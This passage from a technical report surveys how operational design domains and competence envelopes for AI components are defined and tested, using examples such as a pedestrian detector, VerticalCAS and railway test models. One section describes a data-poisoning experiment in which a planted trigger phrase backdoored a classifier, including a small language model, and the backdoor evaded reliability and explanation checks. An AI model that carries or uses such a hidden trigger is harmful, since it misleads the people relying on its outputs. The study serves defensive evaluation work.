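If two records give a condition scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the others give it 0, its affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Next, if any record labelled outside scores above the permitted maximum, say 0.01, the program repeatedly shrinks the function that contributes most until the score is low enough. Finally, it uses the calibration records to choose a threshold *ζ*, and a condition is inside the ODD if *α*(*x*) ≥ *ζ*. With a budget of 10%, a future valid record from the same source should fall outside at most 10% of the time.

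Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial domains with known boundaries and compared it with a convex hull, the shape a rubber band would enclose if stretched around the points. They scored each estimate by dividing the area it shares with the true domain by the total area the two cover. On a banana-shaped domain, the new method scored 0.775 and the hull 0.338. On a ring, the method scored 0.892 and the hull 0.898, but the hull includes the hole, which is outside the true domain.

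They also used data for the two kinds of collision-avoidance advice, with 622,110 records for the vertical network and 385,925 for the horizontal one, and compared the results with an independently defined ODD for each. Over 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD, compared with 79% of all test points for the vertical network and 74% for the horizontal one. But at the calibrated threshold the method accepted only 59% and 46% of the valid points, respectively, because the records did not cover large parts of the known ODD. Half of the test points were small displacements of recorded ones, so the acceptance rates would probably have been even lower for points spread evenly over the ODD.

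Another test removed a whole region from the vertical data. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of the test points in that region. The new method accepted 4.2% without examples labelled as outside and 0.55% with them. The method is therefore good at staying close to the data and at applying known exclusions.

If a developer draws the ODD's boundary around the data, coverage will be close to 100% however poor the collection was. A team that never recorded fog would get an ODD without fog, and nothing in the result would show that fog was missing. The collision-avoidance test shows how large such a gap can be, and Christensen and colleagues could measure it only because they had another ODD to compare with.

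They accept much of this criticism. They write that the derived ODD reflects where the data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and excludes valid conditions that don't. They want developers to use the method alongside expert judgement, as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case, and to establish safety inside the boundary separately. Under the tabular method's stricter instructions, developers should explore a dataset to find new attributes but should not simply generate an ODD from it.

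This reply works if the derived boundary only restricts operation, since excluding a valid condition makes the system less useful but does not expose it to unfamiliar ones. It does not support a claim that the dataset is complete, because completeness has to be checked against a list of conditions from another source. Calibration doesn't help either, because it uses records from the same source as the dataset, and Christensen and colleagues have not tested what happens when conditions shift or labels are wrong. The method also cannot add a parameter that nobody recorded. If the take-off data had no temperature column, the boundary would fit Mach number and altitude closely and still include the warm-air case.

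### The network's own domain

None of these methods starts from the trained network. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP computer safety conference, Ryan and McDermid argue that this can give engineers false confidence. People divide the world into categories such as rain, junctions and cyclists, while a network processes arrays of numbers. The network's weaknesses need not match any of those categories. Fog, for example, may be harder for a human driver than for the network.

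One of their examples is a piece of street art that an image-recognition program labelled as a bus. The other is the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system kept reclassifying a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, lost the information about the pedestrian's path, and failed to warn a distracted safety driver. In their view, a more formal ODD or more training data will at best "plug a few more holes".

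They suggest that developers write a human-readable domain to design the network, then examine the trained network to find out what it can actually handle. For each gap between the two, safety engineers would look for a safeguard elsewhere in the system. They would retrain only if the gap was serious and no other measure dealt with it better, since retraining can change the network's real domain and force them to repeat the safety analysis.

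Ryan and McDermid present no experiment and say they are unsure how feasible this is. They would have to translate whatever they found in the network's numbers back into terms a safety engineer could use. Their own examples, a mural and a person pushing a bicycle, are easy to put into words, which suggests that human vocabulary is less of an obstacle than they think, at least for these failures. It is harder to know which of the countless things one could describe belong on the list, and examining the network might well help with that.

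### Tracing data to attributes and back

EASA only requires developers to trace parameters between its two levels, but they also need to trace them to the individual records. For the pedestrian detector, for example, the van's rain limit of 0 to 7.6 mm/h translates into image properties such as contrast and drops on the lens. To cover these properties, the developer requests images at several rain rates, by day and under street lamps, from the same camera in the same position.

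Each image then needs a record of the rain rate when it was taken. The network does not use this number, but Werner and colleagues insist that such conditions still belong in the constituent ODD and the dataset. If nobody records the rain rate at the time, someone will have to guess it from the image later.

Tracing in the other direction starts from a record in the dataset. Suppose some images have mud on the lens and the ODD has no attribute for mud. If the constituent has to cope with mud, the ODD needs a limit for it. Otherwise, the images do not belong in the training set. An attribute can also lack a counterpart at system level for a good reason. Lens distortion, for example, is a property of the camera and would mean little in a description of streets and weather. The reviewer has to distinguish these cases from forgotten links.

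Some features of the DLR methods help in practice. The sensor column in the constituent's table shows which attributes, and therefore which data, to recheck when the manufacturer replaces a sensor. When Christensen and colleagues' program merges similar records, it keeps their identifiers and counts, so an engineer can trace a point on the boundary back to the original recordings.

A trace also helps engineers interpret an unexpected reading. If a cargo aircraft takes off at Mach 0.45, they can check whether the limit of 0.4 came from a decision to exclude cargo aircraft or from an oversight. If the exclusion was deliberate, the operator has used the system outside its ODD. If it was an oversight, the developer has to correct the ODD and collect more data.

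Tracing cannot reveal a condition that is missing from both the ODD and the data. If the van's developer never thought of floods and its test drivers never encountered one, every attribute will still match some images and every image will match an attribute, so the check will show no gap.

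## How a competence envelope is defined

Even if the van's developer has matched every attribute in the ODD to a set of images, it still doesn't know how well the pedestrian detector works in any of those conditions. The conditions in which the detector works well enough form its *competence envelope*, so the developer has to decide what "well enough" means before it can define the envelope.

That takes four choices. There is a model *f*, an evaluator *V* that accepts or rejects each output, a reference distribution *D* that gives the mix of cases, and a threshold *t*. If *w* is a condition such as "dry night", the envelope is

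{ *w* : P(*V* accepts *f*(*x*)) ≥ *t*, where *x* is a random case from *D* within *w* }

To test whether dry nights belong in the envelope, an evaluator runs the detector on dry-night cases in the proportions that *D* gives and calculates the share of outputs that pass *V*. If *t* is 0.99, dry nights are inside when that share is at least 99%.

A team can test only a limited number of cases, so it cannot know the true share exactly. The *evidenced envelope* therefore uses a lower confidence bound, a value that the true share is unlikely to fall below. Suppose the detector succeeds in 995 of 1,000 dry-night tests. The observed rate is 0.995, but the 95% lower bound is about 0.9895. Dry nights may well be inside the true envelope, but they stay outside the evidenced one until further tests raise the bound enough.

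A developer should keep its ODD inside the evidenced envelope, although SAE International's definition of an ODD doesn't require this. (Whether anyone should then deploy the van is a separate decision.)

### One detector in two cities

The numbers in this example are invented. A detector has the same four success rates everywhere, but two cities differ in their weather and hours of traffic.

| Condition | Success rate | Share of encounters in the first city | Share of encounters in the second city |
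|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 0.999 | 70% | 30% |
| Dry night | 0.99 | 20% | 20% |
| Rain by day | 0.97 | 8% | 30% |
| Rain at night | 0.90 | 2% | 20% |

In the first city the average success rate is 0.70 × 0.999 + 0.20 × 0.99 + 0.08 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.9929. In the second it is 0.9687. If the standard is an average of 0.99, the detector passes in the first city and fails in the second.

The average also obscures differences between conditions in the city where the detector passes. The detector misses 710 pedestrians in 100,000 encounters. Rainy nights make up only 2% of those encounters but account for 200 of the misses, so the detector misses one in ten pedestrians on rainy nights.

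If the standard of 0.99 applies to each condition separately, the envelope includes dry days and dry nights and excludes rainy days and rainy nights. The envelope is then the same in both cities, but an ODD limited to dry weather covers 90% of encounters in the first city and 50% in the second.

A per-condition standard still needs a reference distribution, because the score for each condition is an average. Suppose the detector scores 0.995 on lit streets on dry nights and 0.97 on unlit ones. If 20% of dry-night encounters are on unlit streets, the combined rate is 0.99 and dry nights meet the standard. In a district where 60% are on unlit streets, the rate is 0.98 and dry nights fail it. The developer could split dry nights into two conditions, which would keep lit streets in the envelope and remove unlit ones, but each new condition needs its own test data.

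The envelope depends just as much on the evaluator. Suppose the original evaluator accepts a detection if it comes in time for the van to brake, and a stricter one requires it one second earlier. With the same software and streets, switching to the stricter evaluator lowers the detector's score on dry nights to 0.97 and leaves the other three scores unchanged. Only dry days now meet the per-condition standard. The first city's average falls to 0.9889, so the detector now fails there too.

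### Competence at a single input

A developer who keeps splitting conditions eventually arrives at single inputs. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, define competence at that level for classifiers, which are models that assign an input to one of several categories. The user chooses an error function, a tolerance *δ* and a threshold *ε*. The classifier is competent at input *x* if

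P(error at *x* < *δ*) > *ε*

The error function and the tolerance together serve as the evaluator, and the threshold serves as *t*. The threshold is called a "risk threshold", but it is a minimum probability of success, so a higher value is stricter. The usual notion of a classifier's confidence is a special case in which the error is 0 for the right label and 1 for any other.

The correct label is unknown when the system is in use, so the probability that its error is acceptable has to be estimated. Rajendran and LeVine estimate it with the ALICE score, which multiplies the probability that the input resembles the training data by the total probability of the labels that would make the error acceptable.

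Suppose an image has a 0.9 probability of resembling the training data, and the detector has labelled it "pedestrian". A second classifier, trained on the detector's internal activity, gives probabilities of 0.80 for a pedestrian, 0.15 for a cyclist and 0.05 for a signpost. A strict evaluator accepts only the exact label, so the score is 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. A lenient evaluator might also accept a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian, since the van should brake for both, which raises the score to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. With a threshold of 0.8, the detector is competent on this image under the lenient evaluator but not the strict one.

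Rajendran and LeVine's score sets the chance of success on unfamiliar inputs to zero. They assume that nobody can estimate this chance from familiar data alone, and they would rather underrate the model than overrate it. A restrictive ODD treats unlisted conditions the same way. But "unfamiliar" here means far from the training data in the network's internal representation, so a take-off reading that looks ordinary only because nobody recorded the temperature could count as familiar.

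In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles was tested on a mixture of such photographs and pictures of house numbers. The error function counted a failure only if the correct label was not among those the network could give. It therefore counted a cat labelled as a dog as a success, although a user who wanted to find cats would consider that an error.

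The test measured how well each score ranked the images by competence, with 1 as a perfect ranking. When nine in ten images were house numbers, ALICE scored 0.868 and the network's own confidence scored 0.458. For a well-trained network on familiar images, the two scored almost the same, at 0.978 and 0.975. The method seems to help most when a model is badly trained or is given unfamiliar inputs, although the evidence comes from small images and older networks.

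A system can meet a regional standard and still lack pointwise competence at some inputs, because the success rate for a condition is the average of the success probabilities at its inputs, weighted by *D*. If 0.5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a detector that misses all of them can still reach an overall success rate of 0.995 and meet a standard of 0.99.

### Who judges, and what they are judging

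When a system makes a series of decisions, the evaluator has more to examine than a label. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a driverless truck that has to deliver doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. An *evaluator* compares the outcomes with a *competency standard* in a given *context*, which includes the roads, the sensors and the truck's hardware.

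The evaluator could be the dispatcher, the owner of the bakery or a city official, and the standard could be the delivery time, the share of damaged doughnuts or the number of police tickets. A truck that speeds through town might meet the dispatcher's standard but fail the official's on the same trip.

Israelsen and colleagues also separate what the system achieves from how it achieves it. The truck may arrive safely after a bad decision because the gang's motorcycles broke down. An evaluator that only counts deliveries would record a success, but that success would be a poor guide to the next trip. They therefore propose five indicators of competence, an approach they call *factorized machine self-confidence*. One compares the expected outcomes with the standard. The others cover whether the system has interpreted the user's wishes correctly, whether its model of the world is accurate,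 whether its planning method is good enough, and how well it has performed in the past.

The outcome indicator should fall when the standard becomes stricter, such as when the truck has less time or must make an extra stop far from its destination. The truck's abilities haven't changed, but it is less likely to meet the standard, like the detector on dry nights.

In this scheme the system can evaluate itself, which helps a dispatcher decide whether to send the truck before there are any results to judge. This also carries a risk, because the system predicts its success with the same model of the world that it uses to plan. If the model leaves out flooded roads, the truck may plan a route through one and still calculate a high chance of success. The indicator for model accuracy should catch some of these cases, but only once the truck's observations differ from its predictions. Israelsen and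 colleagues accept that perceived competence may differ from actual competence. The National Academies' advice to separate the people who verify a system from those who build it is even more important when the system verifies itself.

The definition also has to make clear what the system is. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that a language model often runs inside a controller, a program that writes its prompts, checks its answers and decides whether to try again. When people say that a model knows something, they may mean either the trained model or the whole workflow.

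Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a controller catches every wrong answer and allows one more attempt. If the attempts are independent, the workflow succeeds 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time. It meets a standard of 0.99, while the model alone falls far short. Both results are correct, but for different choices of *f*. The workflow also uses more computation, so Sunehag compares systems at a stated computation budget and with the same outside help.

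### Competence that people can predict

Two models can have equally large envelopes and still differ in how easy it is to write an ODD for them. Zhou, Casares and colleagues illustrate this in *Predictable artificial intelligence* with six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F, that all have an average success rate of 62.5%. Car A's success depends mainly on how winding the road is, car B's mainly on fog, and C's and D's on both. The results for E and F follow no simple pattern.

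A developer could write a useful ODD for car A with a single limit on bends. For car F, the developer would have to list many narrow sets of conditions or exclude most of the conditions in which the car drives well.

Zhou and colleagues define a system's *valid operating range* as the tasks on which people can reliably predict that it will be correct and safe. In their formal version, a subset of situations must have an average predicted success of at least *ω* and an average prediction error of at most *σ*. One way to measure that error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result. If someone forecasts success with probability 0.9, the score is 0.01 when the system succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

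Both requirements are necessary. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a program that is useless even though its failures are perfectly predictable, because it always sends complaints to the wrong department.

They argue that AI developers should put predictability ahead of performance. The six-car example is a good argument for predictability when performance is equal, since an operator can avoid car A's failures by keeping it off winding roads but can't do anything similar for car F. The example doesn't show which car to choose when performance differs. In a mountainous region, where car A would have to stay in the garage for much of the year, many operators would sensibly choose car F if it succeeded on 99.99% of journeys, even if nobody could foresee its failures.

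A valid operating range also depends on the person or program making the predictions. A driver who knows only the weather forecast can identify fewer safe journeys than one who also has a map of the bends. The map enlarges the part of the competence envelope that the driver can use, but not the envelope itself.

### Requiring faithful explanations as well

A model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons, like the bear detector that relied on snow. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) therefore defines a competence envelope by two standards. The model's predictions must be reliable, and the explanations of its decisions must faithfully reflect how it makes them.

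Their conditions are four kinds of stress. *Drift* is a change in the data since training, *scarcity* is a shortage of data, *contamination* is corrupted or malicious data, and *resource degradation* is a loss of memory, computing power or sensor bandwidth. In their experiments, scarcity is the number of training examples, so each level of scarcity produces a different trained model. In the formula above, that changes *f* but not *w*. Scarcity therefore differs from an ODD condition such as fog, which a van can encounter while driving.

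#### The two standards and the existence result

They measure reliability with *conformal prediction*, in which a model gives a set of possible answers and a calibration step makes the sets large enough to include the right answer, say, 90% of the time. They call the share of sets that include the right answer "coverage". This report calls it the "inclusion rate" to avoid confusion with how much of an ODD the tests reach. The inclusion rate has to be at least 0.88.

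For explanations, they record how much weight the model gives each input feature and compare this profile with a reference. The difference, which they call stability drift, must be at most 0.20, where 0 means the two profiles have the same proportions.

Shakhovska and colleagues prove that such an envelope exists under certain assumptions. With no stress, conformal prediction meets its target and the explanation matches the reference. If both measures change continuously, a little stress should not make either fail its standard, so the envelope includes some conditions around the starting point. If both also only get worse as stress increases, the envelope has no holes between the starting point and its boundary. In each direction, the boundary is where either standard first fails.

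The proof does not show whether the model's reasons were good. The reference is the explanation at the start, so the two necessarily match there. The proof also requires the inclusion rate to start above the target, but conformal prediction guarantees only that the rate is at least equal to the target. If the rate starts at the target and falls immediately, the envelope may be a single point. The experiments avoid this problem by using a limit of 0.88, below the 0.90 target.

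#### What the experiments found

The main experiment used 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on the war in Ukraine. Shakhovska and colleagues trained a simple model to predict from a message's text whether people would forward it widely. They used between 300 and 4,000 training messages from January 2026 and tested the model on messages from each month from January to May. Only four of the 25 combinations of training size and test month met both standards. These used 2,400 or 4,000 training messages and were tested on messages from January or February.

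Four of their results show how much the choice of evaluator matters.

| Training messages | Test month | Accuracy | Inclusion rate (at least 0.88) | Explanation difference (at most 0.20) | Meets both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | January | 72% | 0.906 | 0.33 | No |
| 4,000 | January | 87% | 0.953 | 0.128 | Yes |
| 4,000 | February | 76% | 0.891 | 0.128 | Yes |
| 4,000 | May | 66% | 0.810 | 0.128 | No |

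An evaluator that checked only the inclusion rate would accept the model trained on 300 messages. One that checked only explanations would accept the large model in May, when it was wrong a third of the time. Someone who wanted 80% accuracy would accept only the large model in January, and would be surprised that a competence envelope included the February result.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that both standards are necessary, because reliability fails when the data drift and explanations fail when training data are scarce. Some of this follows from the design. The explanation difference is the same in every month because it describes a model trained in January, and testing that model in May doesn't change its weights. Conformal prediction compensates for a weak model by giving larger sets of answers, so it tends to keep the inclusion rate near its target even with little training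 data.

The Telegram data also cast doubt on the assumption that more stress always makes performance worse. On the supplement's drift scale, March is further from January (0.746) than May is (0.572). Yet the model trained on 1,200 messages passed in March, with an inclusion rate of 0.892, and failed in May, with a rate of 0.840.

The general pattern appeared again in 36,642 Reddit posts about climate and across five types of model. In a further test on eight standard text collections, more training data again made the explanations more stable, but the difference fell only from about 0.37 to about 0.27, and no model fell within the envelope.

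#### Does combined stress shrink the envelope faster?

Shakhovska and colleagues had expected stresses to reinforce one another. They tested this for one pair, scarcity and mislabelled training data, by fitting the formula

error = *e*₀ + *aσ* + *bρ* + *cσρ*

where *σ* is scarcity and *ρ* is contamination. If *c* is positive, the two together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. The estimates were −0.03 for Telegram, −0.03 for Reddit and +0.03 for a set of breast cancer records, none of them clearly above zero.

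The raw Telegram figures show the same pattern. With 4,000 correctly labelled messages, the error rate was 20.9%. Cutting the training set to 300 messages raised it by 8.9 points, and mislabelling 30% of the messages raised it by 12 points. With both changes together, the error rate was 38.4%, lower than the 41.8% expected from adding the two increases.

They accept that the strongest form of their hypothesis fails, but still say that the envelope shrinks under combined stress, because one stress can break the reliability standard while another breaks the explanation standard. That is true of any envelope with two requirements, and it gives engineers no formula for predicting how far the boundary will move. They did not estimate how drift interacts with any other stress, which is probably what an operator would most want to know.

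#### What an unused input can hide

The paper's title refers to a theorem about two models that make identical predictions on all the test data, although one of them gives heavy weight to an input that is zero throughout the tests. No measure of those predictions can distinguish the models. In a constructed example, both models were right 82% of the time until that input became nonzero, when one model's accuracy fell to 41%.

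This argues strongly against relying on predictions from one distribution, but less strongly that only explanations can help, because a reference distribution that included cases with the input active would also tell the models apart. However, someone has to think of including those cases, as with the van and the flood.

Shakhovska and colleagues tested the idea by sabotaging a model trained on Telegram messages. They planted a rare phrase in up to 80% of the training messages labelled as widely forwarded. An attacker could then add the phrase to an unpopular message, and the model would label it as popular 88% of the time, up from 28%. Accuracy on similarly altered test messages *rose* from 73% to 89%, and the inclusion rate stayed at about 0.90.

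The explanation difference did rise with the attack, but only from 0.10 to 0.18, which is under the limit of 0.20. The sabotaged model would have passed both standards. A lower limit would have caught it, but would also have excluded the clean models trained on 2,400 messages, whose difference was 0.18 too. In a similar test with a small language model, checking explanations on clean text did not reveal the hidden trigger. Explanations can add useful evidence, but with these thresholds they are not yet a dependable safeguard.

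### When the evaluator changes

Standards often change during a project, such as when the van's developer decides that detections must come a second earlier. The success rate on dry nights falls from 0.99 to 0.97 because the standard is stricter, but a manager who sees only the two numbers may think the detector has got worse.

*General Machine Learning Theory for Learning Under Variable Regimes* (Osmani, 2026) proposes a condition for comparing results across such a change. Each evaluator has a *protected core*, the part that must stay the same for the learning problem to stay the same. It could be a limit on risk, a safety rule or an order of preference. Two evaluators are equivalent if their cores match or if someone has certified them as equivalent. Only results that concern the core can be compared.

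For the van, the core might be that completely missing any pedestrian in its path counts as a failure. Both evaluators include this rule, so the team can compare the number of complete misses before and after the change. If the new evaluator excluded pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars, the core would be different, and a lower count might only mean that the team had stopped counting some misses.

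Every detection that passes the stricter evaluator would also have passed the older one, so any condition that meets the new standard would have met the old one at the same threshold. The new envelope therefore lies inside the old one. Some conditions in the old envelope may not meet the new standard, so the team has to rescore its old results to find out which ones remain.

Osmani's theory doesn't specify which core a team should choose, only that the core must be relevant and must not make every change acceptable. Osmani notes that checking whether a change is legitimate may be very hard or even impossible for complex systems. The most practical lesson is to write down what must not change before editing the evaluator.

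### Does this make competence arbitrary?

If competence depends on the evaluator, the distribution and the threshold, a company may seem able to make any model count as competent by choosing all three to suit it. For example, the maker of the detector could advertise a success rate of 0.9929 without saying that it was measured in a dry city with a lenient evaluator.

But a relative claim can still be true or false. A car's stopping distance is a measurable fact, even though it depends on the car's speed and the road surface. Once someone has fixed *f*, *V*, *D* and *t*, other people can likewise measure the success rate, and they may find that the company's claim is wrong.

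They can only do so if the company describes the test properly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such a description covers. It identifies the system, including its version, and the conditions of the test, such as settings, tools and limits on computation. It also gives the source of the inputs, the criteria for a good output, who or what applied them, and the instructions given to the evaluator. The paper separates the criterion from the metric that measures it, because a team that confuses the two can't ask whether the metric is a good one. For the van, the criterion might be "notices pedestrians in time", and the metric might be the share of boxes that overlap a labelled person.

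This reply answers only part of the objection, because a company can precisely describe a test that is irrelevant. Someone still has to argue that the reference distribution resembles the streets where the van will drive, and that the evaluator counts the failures that hurt people. Those arguments require evidence about the city and judgements about acceptable harm, which no definition of competence can supply.

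Buyers can judge a system much better if the company publishes a result for each condition as well as the average. Officials in the rainier city could weight the results by their own city's conditions, get 0.9687, and reject the van without running any tests. This calculation assumes that a rainy night is much the same in both cities. If the rainier city has darker streets, even 0.9687 may be too high.

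## How performance inside the boundary is tested

Officials in the rainier city can calculate 0.9687 for the van only if someone has tested its detector on rainy nights often enough to trust the figure of 0.90. Tests inside an ODD therefore have to cover every declared condition and produce results that support the required success rate in each one. A developer who films one pedestrian on one rainy night has covered rainy nights, but still has almost no idea how often the detector fails on them.

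### Counting cells and trials

To measure coverage, engineers usually divide each attribute's range into intervals called bins. A *cell* is one combination of bins, such as a local road in moderate rain under street lamps at 20 to 30 km/h. Coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test. Ten attributes with five bins each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells.

Each cell also needs enough trials. If the detector fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs enough trials that a detector with *p* = 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect run:

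0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That makes about 3,000 trials per cell and 29 billion for the whole ODD, which would take over 900 years at one trial a second. One trial per cell would take less than four months, but a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%.

The trials also have to be independent, and 3,000 video frames of the same woman crossing the same street are closer to one trial than to 3,000. With so many cells, some will also pass or fail by chance. Of every 1,000 cells with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about 50 will get through 3,000 trials without a failure. A detector that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000.

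### Ways to cut the number

*Combinatorial testing* covers every combination of values for a few attributes at a time instead of every cell. Ten attributes with five bins each form 45 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations in total. Each test covers 45 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all.

*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for simulated driving tests, measures the share of single bins and the share of pairs of bins that a set of tests has reached. It includes pairs because driving failures often come from an interaction between the surroundings and someone's behaviour. Its score is a weighted average of the two shares. With equal weights, tests that reach every bin but only 20% of the pairs score 60%, so a developer should publish both shares as well as the average.

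Pairwise tests can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as rain, darkness and a cyclist. Forty tests can include at most 40 of the 125 combinations of values for any three attributes. A single test of a combination is also less likely to reveal a fault in a learned component. When two settings together trigger a fault in a conventional program, the program will usually fail every time they coincide, so one test finds the fault. A learned detector might miss only 2% of pedestrians under those two settings, so it will probably pass a single test.

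Engineers can also reduce the number of cells. The savings below are invented, but they show how each method works.

Grouping merges related attributes. Combining the type and intensity of precipitation into one attribute with five bins leaves nine attributes and 1,953,125 cells. The risk is that light snow and light rain share a bin and every test in that bin uses rain.

Some combinations are physically impossible and can be removed. If these make up 60% of the cells, 781,250 remain. But the developer may be wrong about what is impossible. For example, a rule that excludes snow-covered roads on warm days would remove conditions that occur on many spring afternoons in the mountains.

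A smoothness assumption lets tests in one cell count towards similar cells nearby. If the developer pools cells in groups of 100, about 7,800 groups remain, and testing them all takes 23 million trials. Smoothness is the riskiest of the three assumptions. A group can have an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 even though the detector fails 10% of the time in one cell, if it never fails in the other 99. Neural networks can also be far from smooth. In a well-known case, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change too slight for people to notice.

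### Covering the ODD of VerticalCAS

EASA wants test data to cover the whole constituent ODD, but doesn't specify how a developer should demonstrate this. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure and applies it to VerticalCAS, a research system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft.

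Their procedure starts by grouping parameters. VerticalCAS has only five variables, so they group none of them. For larger ODDs, they advise developers to temporarily split merged attributes and check that no new dangerous behaviour appears.

The next step, dependency analysis, sorts relationships into those that follow from physics and those that engineers can only estimate from data. Estimated relationships show which cells are unlikely, but full coverage still requires testing those cells. VerticalCAS has two important physical relationships. The altitude difference that matters depends on the time left before the aircraft are closest, and the danger depends on whether they are moving vertically toward or away from each other.

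Stefani and colleagues then turn these relationships into constraints. They define a conflict as a vertical gap of less than 100 feet at the closest point. In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level and VerticalCAS's own aircraft climbs or descends at up to 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. With *τ* seconds left, the largest gap that can still become a conflict is

*h*max = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3*τ*) feet

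With ten seconds left, this is 633 feet, so they remove cells with larger gaps. With about 26 seconds or more left, they keep the full range of 1,500 feet. A second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

The fourth step sets the bin sizes. The method calls for narrow bins where a variable strongly affects safety and wide ones elsewhere. For the trial, Stefani and colleagues assumed that every part of each range was equally critical, so each variable has bins of equal width. The altitude bins are 30 feet wide, less than the height of an Airbus A320. They also reduced two variables to a single bin each.

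| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude difference | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine values | 9 | 1 |
| Combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The constraints reduced the 192,000 combinations by 60.2%, to 76,416. A program then compared the remaining combinations with 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, and counted a combination as covered if at least one row fell inside it. The simulations had covered 2,001 combinations, or 2.62%. Coverage was slightly higher without the constraints, at 3.36%, because the constraints removed most of the combinations the simulations had reached.

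The low coverage was unsurprising, since nobody had designed those simulations to cover the ODD. The list of the 74,415 uncovered combinations is the useful result, because engineers can convert each one back into altitudes, speeds and times, run a scenario there, and repeat the analysis until the list is empty.

Stefani and colleagues say the 60% reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination, but this depends on the simplifications. Most of the overall reduction came from the two variables with a single bin, which cut the number of combinations by a factor of 288. Because the network receives the previous advice as an input, full coverage of the 76,416 combinations could miss a fault that appears only after the network has told the pilot to descend. The altitude limit also assumes that the other aircraft flies level. If that aircraft can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute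 too, the relevant gap with ten seconds left is 1,167 feet, as their method allows for. The second constraint is questionable because aircraft that are moving apart are safe only as long as the network doesn't tell one of them to turn back towards the other, which is one of the errors that tests should look for.

Stefani and colleagues accept that coverage shows only that a region has been tested, so the model may still behave wrongly there. To include these combinations in the evidenced envelope at a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 independent trials of each, or 229 million in total.

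### Drawing tests in proportion to use

A tester who only wants the average failure rate can ignore the number of cells in the ODD. If the tester draws situations at random, in the proportions in which they will occur in use, 3,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the average is below 1 in 1,000.

The average is weak evidence of performance in rare conditions. Three thousand trials can cover at most 0.03% of the 9.8 million cells. A condition that occurs once in 100,000 situations has about a 3% chance of appearing in the sample, yet the detector could fail every time it occurs.

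To draw the sample, the tester must know how often each situation occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes describing the whole ODD as a probability distribution. The description starts as a tree of objects and their properties. For a railway, the tree includes tracks, signals, road crossings and weather, and divides each property into classes, such as "slightly curved" and "very curved".

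The modeller then gives the probability of each class on its own and describes how properties depend on one another. For example, some kinds of line have sharper curves than others. The modeller can mark this relationship as "linear" instead of entering the probability of every curve on every kind of line. An algorithm works out the joint probabilities and produces a *Bayesian network*, a chart of linked choices in which each choice affects the odds of the next. The program can recalculate the probabilities when someone adds a class, which saves a lot of work.

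To create a test, a program makes the choices in order and produces an abstract case, such as a fast train on a curved regional line in rain. It then replaces each class with a number from that class's range. For example, "fast" means 50 to 150 km/h and might become 87 km/h. A simulator can then build a scene from the numbers.

Wiesbrock also gives a rule for deciding in advance how many tests to run, which allows for some failures. If *p*₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and *p* is the rate the developer expects, the test needs

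*n* ≥ (*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)²

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good system and passing a bad one, and both are 1.645 for risks of 5%. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 trials and the expected rate is half that, *n* is about 31,500, and a system that meets the expected rate will probably fail around 16 times. The 3,000-trial test is much shorter, but such a system would pass it only 22% of the time.

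Wiesbrock argues that the raw score from combinatorial testing is not a valid success rate, because the method selects cases without regard to how common they are. Wiesbrock also explains that testers with enough results for each class can weight them by frequency, so developers can use the same tests to get a valid success rate as well.

Wiesbrock built a model of a simple railway ODD and generated simulated scenes from it, with a train, two cars, signals, a station and a wood, which shows that such a model can be written and used to produce test cases. An earlier project used a rudimentary version to prepare tests for a railway object detector, but Wiesbrock leaves a detailed test of an AI system, and a comparison with conventional methods, as the next step. Many of the probabilities in the example are placeholders. For instance, cars do not slow down as they approach the railway, and all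 their speeds are treated as equally likely. If a developer used those figures in a real test, the success rate would not reflect performance on a real railway.

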